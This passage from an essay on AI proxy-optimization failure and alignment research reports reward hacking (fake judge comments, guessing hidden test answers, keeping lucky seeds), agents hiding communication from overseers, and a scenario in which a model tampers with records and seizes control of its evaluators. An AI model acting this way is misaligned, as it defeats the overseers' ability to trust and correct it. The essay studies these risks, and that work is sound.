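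Shah thought this was possible but unlikely, because developers would probably train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer replied that such systems would have to compete with others optimized purely for business results.

Clarke conceded part of Shah's point but argued that human institutions are built around people who start at the bottom and learn as they rise, whereas a company could copy a finished AI system into any role. The best way to organize AI workers might therefore be very different from a human institution and harder to understand. Shah agreed that this could happen and said the argument for expecting AI organizations to be about as open as human institutions was not particularly strong.

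The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Shah was right that the agents would use ordinary language. OpenAI could read the agents' plans and see which agents had objected, and its review covered billions of past runs. No employer has comparable records of its staff's thoughts. But Ofer was right about unrecognized channels, since the agents built their message board out of a system meant for storing software. The language may not stay informative, either. Fortune's September article reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior.

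Access matters at least as much as interpretability. A bank's customers can talk to its employees, and some employees will talk to a newspaper. But usually only the company that runs an AI system can read its records, so outsiders may be unable to inspect even a system that is easy to interpret.

### Signs that would distinguish hidden drift from none

The most direct test is to compare an indicator that organizations are trying to influence with one that nobody has a reason to influence. A constant gap between them may only mean that one of them is inaccurate. Drift would make the gap widen after AI systems began optimizing the first indicator, and widen most where they optimized it hardest. If police reports and victim surveys moved together for years in cities that relied heavily on AI, that would be evidence against drift.

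New measures can help detect drift because nobody has had time to game them. Without drift, about half of them should show that things are better than the usual figures indicate, and about half that things are worse. Chance alone would make 15 or more of 20 new measures come out worse only about 2% of the time. Researchers would have to choose the measures in advance, though, since people tend to build new ones where they already suspect a problem.

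Organizations could also check a random sample of their AI systems' work far more thoroughly than usual. If 300 such checks found no hidden flaws, the true rate of hidden flaws would probably be below 1%. It would be a bad sign if the gap between what ordinary and thorough reviews find grew steadily. This method works only where a thorough review can settle whether the work is flawed, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty of overseeing smarter systems to the lack of such a check.

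OpenAI already uses one indicator in roughly this way. It has AI models look for conversations in which a user's mood gets worse, then asks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a problem. The company deliberately doesn't train its models to improve users' moods, because that training would make the indicator unreliable. The method still can't find failures that leave users happy, which matter most for hidden drift.

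Reports from the public are independent of the companies but hard to interpret. Common Dreams describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected thousands of complaints about AI systems from the social network X. Reports of lying, disobedience and similar behavior had increased nearly fivefold in six months. If people's use of agents had grown by the same amount, the rate per task wouldn't have changed. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents had performed, and the companies hold that information.

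An independent indicator can reveal drift only if it stays independent. A city might use an AI system to conduct its victim survey and judge the system by how many people finish the interview. The system could learn to skip upsetting questions about crime. The survey would then record fewer crimes and appear to confirm falling police figures, whether or not the city had become safer.

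## How bad the outcome would be and whether it could be reversed

A society that discovers a drift late may still recover if it can change the systems it relies on. Christiano's 2019 post said little about what would prevent recovery, or about how people would live if the drift continued. In 2020, Clarke spent about 70 hours on the first question, which is about lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer change even if they want to. Clarke also added some rough thoughts on the second question.

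### Five obstacles to changing course

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could lock in a bad outcome:

1. Collective action problems: a company or police department that gives up a flawed but effective AI system falls behind those that keep theirs, so nobody wants to go first.
2. Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
3. Genuine ambiguity: people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because they are richer and the measured results look good.
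4. Dependency: society can no longer function without AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take over.
5. Opposition: the AI systems mislead people or resist changes that would lower their scores.

The first three mostly delay a response, and Clarke uses the last two, dependency and opposition, to explain why the delay might never end. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also considered those two the main reasons to expect lock-in.

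Clarke compares dependence on AI to dependence on electricity. If research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to refute the research or modify the network, but would be unlikely to give it up. Ben Pace's summary of the debate on LessWrong, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, compares giving up AI to living like the Amish, only more extreme. Skills would also disappear. If AI replaced doctors and the medical schools closed, half of the remaining doctors would retire within about 20 years, assuming careers of 40 years.

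A society that couldn't manage without AI could still replace flawed AI with better AI, just as people can stop burning coal without giving up electricity. Someone would have to know how to build the better AI, and nothing could be preventing the change. Dependency makes a repair slower and more expensive, but doesn't by itself make it impossible.

More capable systems could do more to oppose a repair. A system that only tries to keep today's complaints low has no reason to spend years changing public attitudes to complaining. Clarke suggests that a more general system could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research on better AI, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

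### What the precedents show

Clarke tests the mechanisms against three historical cases. One is climate change, where individual power companies did better by burning fossil fuels, and five large oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 onward. This is good evidence that the first three mechanisms can delay action for decades. But as Clarke acknowledges, the permanent part of the damage is physical. People can still change their power stations, even though they can't quickly undo the warming.

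Agriculture is a better example of dependency. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers because of epidemics, hard physical work and poorer diets, although researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming fed more people, so farming communities could displace their neighbors. After some generations, the farmers could no longer feed themselves by hunting and gathering. A change that arguably made life worse can therefore last for thousands of years without anyone planning it. But agriculture also made later improvements possible, and people kept control of their farms throughout.

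Clarke considers the colonization of New Zealand a fairly close analogy. The Māori were the only people there in 1769, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought wars to keep control.

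This case shows how people can lose control through a series of deals that each benefit them at the time. But the British had interests of their own and an army to defend them. The analogy therefore supports a scenario where people drift into giving power to someone who then refuses to return it. It gives much less support to one where AI systems pursue bad measures but don't care whether people replace them.

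Clarke chose the three cases to illustrate the mechanisms, so they can't show how often the mechanisms lead to lock-in. Clarke recommends looking for cases where the mechanisms didn't lead to lock-in. Wells Fargo and Volkswagen might qualify, since both had strong reasons to protect a false measure and the authorities still stopped them after about a decade.

### Four possible futures

Clarke lists four ways the world could turn out if the drift became permanent:

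- Much worse than today: people become so much less powerful than AI systems that they slowly go extinct, as many insects do now.
- Worse than today: AI cures disease and aging, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
- Better than today: people keep some influence, but their values are only one force among many, and they can use only 1% of the resources that humanity might otherwise have had in space.
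- Much better than today: people correct the measures along the way until these capture much of what they value, though humanity still falls short of its full potential.

Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third future in mind, but isn't sure why it should be the most likely. How bad the outcome would be depends largely on how low the neglected goods can fall, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

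Whether the third future is a catastrophe depends on what one values. Researchers in this field usually count any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone alive is comfortable. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations might be happy with that future. A commenter on *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* pictured Christiano's scenario as a world where everyone leads a great life but the future has lost more than 99% of its potential value. The commenter had mentioned this idea to about six people interested in AI safety, all of whom expected daily life to be worse than today as well.

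In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. That figure accounts for the good chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

### Why a mild outcome might not last

In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that the world would settle into one of the intermediate futures. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems took over the United States and China, Japan's AI systems stayed under human control, and both kinds of state survived.

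Two commenters on Clarke's post also expected mild failures to get worse. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that AI systems capable of long-term planning would bring their owners large economic, political and military gains, so many organizations would deploy them even if the combined result was disastrous. Donald Hobson argued that a goal can be harmless until a system pursues it hard enough. An AI system might at first reduce crime through education and less lead pollution, but a far more powerful one could rewire people's brains to make them obey the law. Hobson thought it might take decades to reach that point.

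The optimistic part of Shulman's argument assumes that fairly well-aligned AI can produce better alignment research. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. People could avoid this if they could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy to begin with.

Greenblatt's 2026 essay for Redwood Research strengthens this reply. Greenblatt expects people to hand over almost all safety research to AI once it reaches a certain level of capability, perhaps in a great hurry. Much of this research is open-ended and hard to check, and Greenblatt found that current models do worst on such work. If each generation of AI does poor alignment research that looks good, the next generation may be no better aligned. Greenblatt calls this situation "Slopolis" and thinks that, around the time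 AI fully automates AI research, it is more likely than a situation dominated by blatant cheating. The poor work of such AI systems could block the recovery Shulman expects, even if they had no goal of blocking it.

Richard Ngo asked in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the flawed systems later. Christiano answered that alignment might be too hard, or that people might put in too little effort before change became extremely fast. He said they might fail when they finally tried to replace the systems. Everything might also look fine to them because they had permanently lost the ability to understand or affect the real world.

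In the interview with Filan, Christiano said the outcome would depend on how people responded. If they seriously tried to turn off AI systems that resisted, violent conflict could result, especially since AI would probably be running most of the important militaries. He thought it more likely that people wouldn't resist much and would become like a very rich person who keeps giving instructions but can never find out why nothing happens.

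### From looking successful to taking control

An appendix to Greenblatt's essay, written mostly by Alex Mallen, describes how a model whose only goal is for its work to look successful could end up seizing power. If the model were far more capable than today's, the most reliable way to achieve that goal might be to control the people and computers that evaluate it.

Attempts to stop models from overselling their work could make this more likely. Companies may start training models on real customer tasks and scoring the results months later, after most tricks have been discovered. This would discourage tricks that are discovered before scoring, but it could also teach models to care about whether anyone ever discovers a trick, and to tamper with the records or the training code. Other AI systems might report this, but according to the appendix, people could see the danger clearly and still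 be unable to stop it.

It also mentions two less direct routes. A model's aims could become more ambitious while it is in use, or a model that seeks high scores could help other AI systems or people who seem likely to take power and reward it.

All of this is speculative, and Greenblatt doesn't think current models have coherent goals of this kind. An agent that cares only about its score on today's task also has little reason to take over a country. The argument holds only if the agent's aims extend much further into the future or the agent is so powerful that a takeover is easy.

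Christiano and Ngo disagreed about how readily a model's aims would extend in this way. Christiano observed that a month is about a million times as long as a second, so a method that works across that range might well work for two years, which is only 24 times as long as a month. Ngo replied that the tasks change as the timescale grows. Keeping reported crime low for ten minutes has little to do with keeping it low for ten years, so training a model on the first might not give it the second as a goal. If the model instead learned to do whatever people would rate highly, which Christiano thought possible, it might eventually deceive them.

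### Three objections and the replies

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, questions whether the drift is likely enough to worry about. Its first objection is that people usually try new tools on everything, quickly notice where they fail, and rarely cause large-scale harm in the process. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimization problems, and tried it on his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he chose a common-sense diet instead.

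Commenters replied that the scenario only applies once AI runs most of the economy, which has no real precedent. Dantzig could also ignore the algorithm's advice, whereas an autonomous system may act before anyone notices a mistake. His errors were also easy to see, so a diet that tasted good but slowly damaged his health would have been a better test.

The second objection is that the drift should have been visible by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. One reply gave biased algorithms as an example, since nobody could measure fairness well enough to train for it. Another cited Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms pushed users toward extreme politics because this made their clicks more predictable, but added that, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Facebook had already changed this. If so, the example also shows that companies can correct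 such systems.

This objection has weakened because there is now good evidence that models exploit flawed scores. There is still little evidence that this has changed the direction of a whole society.

The third objection is that the difference between easy and hard measurement may not matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning. For instance, a country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. AI might therefore advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome most such weaknesses in time, and that getting AI to do what people mean was the most likely exception. The GDP example also partly supports Christiano, because a score that arrives only once a year is hard to learn from.

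Hobson made a more practical case for optimism in the comments on Christiano's post. If AI systems learn by trial and error, they will cause several public scandals before they find a trick that people don't notice, which would make people more cautious and slow deployment. Hobson didn't expect systems of this kind to be much more powerful or less aligned than modern capitalism, though much more advanced AI could make this argument irrelevant.

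Jedlička suggests that the approach of powerful AI might set off a reaction like a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse causes one. If enough people believed AI was about to take control from them, they might force a sudden change of course while they still could. But Jedlička also expects such reactions to bring serious social conflict, which could itself do great harm.

### A survey of researchers

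In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of those researchers, 75 replied.

In one scenario, based on the first part of Christiano's post, AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. The wording excluded cases that also involved a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system or by many influence-seeking ones.

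The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Christiano's first scenario had a mean of 18%, slightly above the 16% for each of the two takeover scenarios. Respondents disagreed a lot. Almost all of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

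Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an account of the full results from 2021, reports that the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying that 10% by the 18% mean gives Christiano's first scenario a probability of about 2%. This is only a rough estimate because it combines a median with a mean.

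The respondents had already chosen to work on AI risk, so they were probably more worried than other experts. They also answered two years before ChatGPT appeared, and their views may have changed a lot since. The survey is best read as showing that AI risk researchers at the time took this scenario about as seriously as the other scenarios and were very unsure about all of them.

### Whether permanence requires power-seeking

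The survey treated permanent drift and takeover as separate outcomes, but in a later remark, quoted in the comments on his 2019 post, Christiano described catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking. He called power-seeking the main way the problem becomes locked in. Someone who agreed would give the survey's first Christiano scenario a very low probability, because they would count most of its catastrophic cases as takeovers.

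There is a good argument for this view. Without power-seeking AI, the obstacles to reform are competition, lobbying, honest disagreement and dependency. These can last a long time, but they don't obviously get harder to overcome over the centuries. A society would have many chances to find a better measure or build a better system, and it would need to succeed only once if the improvement lasted.

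Kulveit and colleagues argue that a catastrophe could happen without hostile AI. They say that if institutions no longer needed people, those institutions, or the few people who still controlled them, could resist demands for reform even if their AI systems did exactly as they were told.

In an interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. Almost everyone doing anything important in that world, counting the AI systems, would oppose going back. People might understand the problem perfectly and still be too weak to act.

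Bad measures can make the world worse, but the result is a catastrophe only if whoever or whatever benefits from the drift also becomes strong enough to prevent people from reversing it. If a city council can replace its police department's AI system whenever it likes, false crime figures are a serious but temporary failure, even if the council takes ten years to discover them. But discovering them won't be enough if the system, its owner or the police can refuse the replacement.

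## Research on training AI for goals that are hard to measure

Replacing a flawed AI system helps only if someone can build a better one, which often means training it for a goal that nobody can measure well. Some researchers try to help people judge the work that AI systems produce. Others try to find out what a model knows, rely on it to generalize from imperfect training, limit how hard it optimizes, or leave it uncertain about its objective.

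### Breaking a question into parts

Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Christiano and two colleagues proposed an early method, iterated amplification, in 2018. Suppose a mayor wants to know whether a policy has made the city safer. The mayor splits the question into smaller ones about hospital admissions, insurance claims and so on. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the mayor combines the answers. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer in one step, and copies of that model help with harder questions.

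The method assumes that a hard judgment can be split into pieces a person can check, and that small errors don't accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 pieces and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Some pieces also remain hard to judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone still has to decide how relevant an experiment is, and experts may disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

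### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and training rewards the copy that a judge picks as the winner. The judge only has to recognize a flaw once the opponent has pointed it out. Debate therefore assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In a simpler version, one model answers and another critiques the answer.

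In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the best evidence that a critic can hold off overoptimization. They trained a model on competition-style math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

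When researchers also trained a critic to convince the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between them, although the gain is only two percentage points. The stability matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

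The critic had to be restrained too, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques to a judge that was biased toward length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less fixed this, but it also made subtle errors harder to explain. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly, which is a little worrying for a method that relies on the truth having an advantage.

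In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and the critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad answers. In these pairings, the critics were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' points instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions in advance. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

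People judging unfamiliar topics are closer to Christiano's voter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew. They aimed for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the true one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Participants who heard from a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

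An accuracy of 57.6% is still a poor basis for training, since random guessing would be right half the time. Weighted group voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The change on related questions could easily have been due to chance, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to them. Weaker AI judges mostly gained little, and some got worse.

Debaters can also win on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used more jargon, greater length, fallacies or a misleading first impression, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No single trick had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least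 one AI judge's verdict, so the effect in ordinary debates is probably smaller. But training selects in much the same way for whatever sways the judge.

### Whether oversight keeps up with stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from evading oversight. They rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where the guard's chance of winning is

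1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

with *E*_G as the guard's rating in that game and *E*_H as the opponent's. Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and an opponent 400 points ahead cuts it to about 9%.

They then calculated how well oversight would work as a chain, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain fails if any check fails. For a final system 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games, which involved finding backdoors in code, spotting a liar and preventing a simulated escape. The rates were even lower for stronger systems.

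Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between games are more informative because they suggest that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

### Scoring with rubrics

Rubrics use AI judgment more cheaply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic pass-or-fail check as a rubric with one item, so longer rubrics extend the same kind of training to work that no single test can grade. The usual reward is a weighted average,

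R = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the item's weight. A model can therefore make up for missing an essential item by meeting several easy ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to give medical advice. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

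Much of the problem came from adding up the rubric items. When a new version grouped them and gave credit only if a whole group was satisfied, the score on the physicians' criteria, which matter more, recovered to 36.8, still well below where the model started. The rubric score rose to 35.0. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, so neither score reflects doctors' own judgments of the answers. Rubrics worked better for creative and other writing, where two AI judges strongly preferred the trained model.

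A stronger grader can reduce undeserved credit, but it doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of newly credited rubric items that three stronger models all judged unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, so the rubric had left out things the judges valued.

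### Asking the model what it knows

A capable model may contain information showing that a result is bad when its judges don't know it is. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of extracting this information and called it eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a model might predict what a vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. Developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the model's internal numbers and answers questions such as whether the money is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough that people know the answer.

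Researchers hope the reporter learns to give answers that match what the model believes. But a reporter whose answers match what a person watching the cameras would believe gets the same score in training. The two reporters' answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

Research on measurement tampering addresses a narrower version of the problem: how to detect faked measurements. Developers measure an outcome in several ways and collect trusted cases, where they know nobody interfered with the measurements. When a new case looks good on every measure, they check whether the model's internal activations resemble those in the trusted cases. This assumes that real and faked success look different inside the model. It also assumes that the trusted cases cover most honest ways to succeed. Otherwise, the detector will flag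 real successes that were achieved in unusual ways.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S_weak − W) / (S_true − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S_weak is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and S_true is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S_weak is 75%, and S_true is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

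The method relies on the strong model already understanding the task well enough to learn the intended task rather than its teacher's mistakes. That is plausible when the mistakes are random, but a consistent mistake is hard to distinguish from the task itself. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), so they can't use it to confirm success on tasks that nobody can check.

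### Optimizing less hard

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in the mid-2010s as an alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with ordinary actions, such as those a human employee might take, each with a probability. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor, however wrong the scores are. If an ordinary action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and *q* is 1%, the chance rises to at most one in 10,000. RLHF's KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only an average.

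A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are, and it covers only a single choice. If a system makes three such choices in a row, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as it would be with ordinary actions. This caution also lowers performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million is 4.9 above it. In a competitive market, a company using quantilizers might lose to one that isn't.

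### Leaving the objective uncertain

An assistance game gives an AI system the same goal as a person but doesn't tell it what that goal is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the idea in 2016. The system starts with a range of guesses about what the person wants, updates them by watching what the person does, and takes the action that looks best on average across those guesses. It therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

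Suppose an AI system's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and can stop it, letting them decide is worth 6 on average. But if they choose wrongly with probability *p*, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*p*, and the system does better by going ahead on its own once *p* exceeds 40%.

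The AI system defers less to people as their judgment gets worse relative to its own. It needs an accurate account of how people's behavior reveals what they want. If it assumes that people approve only of what is good for them, it will treat their approval of its flattery as evidence that it has helped.

### The plan to automate alignment research

All these methods need more work, and AI companies hope that AI agents can do much of it. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps establish whether the next one is safe, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

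Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that using AI agents to do safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent sabotages anything. Much of the research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger one. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for and produce more research than people have time to review.

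Combining correct results is difficult too. Suppose each of ten papers triples the odds that a new model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they raise even odds to about 59,000 to 1. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times what it would be if the papers were independent. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and amplification don't solve this problem, because both methods treat combining the parts as straightforward. Griffin argued that people can't safely wait for deployment to expose a mistake.

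Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which people can test against data, from conceptual research, which they can mostly evaluate only by thinking about it. Philosophy is conceptual, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement in it. But Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical, and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight and generalization, and the results would help people check the conceptual work. The debate experiments are the kind of work Carlsmith has in mind, since researchers can measure whether judges become more accurate.

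The disagreement is mostly about how far experiments can replace judgment. Someone still has to judge whether a result on current models will hold for stronger ones. Experiments could make that judgment easier, but I don't see how they could make it unnecessary.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better methods of weak-to-strong training, a problem with a clear score. The agents trained small models to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

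Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method also worked on math (0.94) and less well on code (0.47). The second-best method worked on math but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it made no significant difference. The summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78, so the best method apparently has not been tested at that scale.

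The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One skipped the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether the code worked. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others repeated the training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. After the researchers patched the setup, the agents found new ways to game it. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected.

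In an August 2026 follow-up with better safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The agents' best methods worked on tests they had never seen and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had no chance to refine them. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

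These results support Carlsmith's optimism about empirical work. They don't resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents had measurable targets throughout. So far, automation has helped most with the parts of alignment research that are easiest to score, as claim 1 of Christiano's argument predicts.

### Which claims success would defeat

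| Method | Claim it would defeat if it worked | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, debate, critiques and rubrics | 1 and 4, because people could score hard goals and judge repairs | Principals may prefer the bad measure |
| Eliciting latent knowledge and detecting tampering | 5, because people could find out what the figures hide | Those who find out may keep it secret |
| Weak-to-strong training | 1, because imperfect lessons would be enough for hard goals | Nobody may be able to confirm that it worked |
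| Quantilizers | 2, because systems would stop before the proxy fails badly | Competitors may optimize harder |
| Assistance games | 2, and 6 where the obstacle is AI that resists correction | Owners may refuse to change the system |
| Automated alignment research | 4, because repairs would come faster | People may trust repairs that don't work |

None of these methods directly prevents the outcome described in claim 3, that many optimized proxies come to steer society as a whole, because this outcome also depends on which goals organizations choose. A company that profits from misleading its customers could use debate to train a system that is better at making money.
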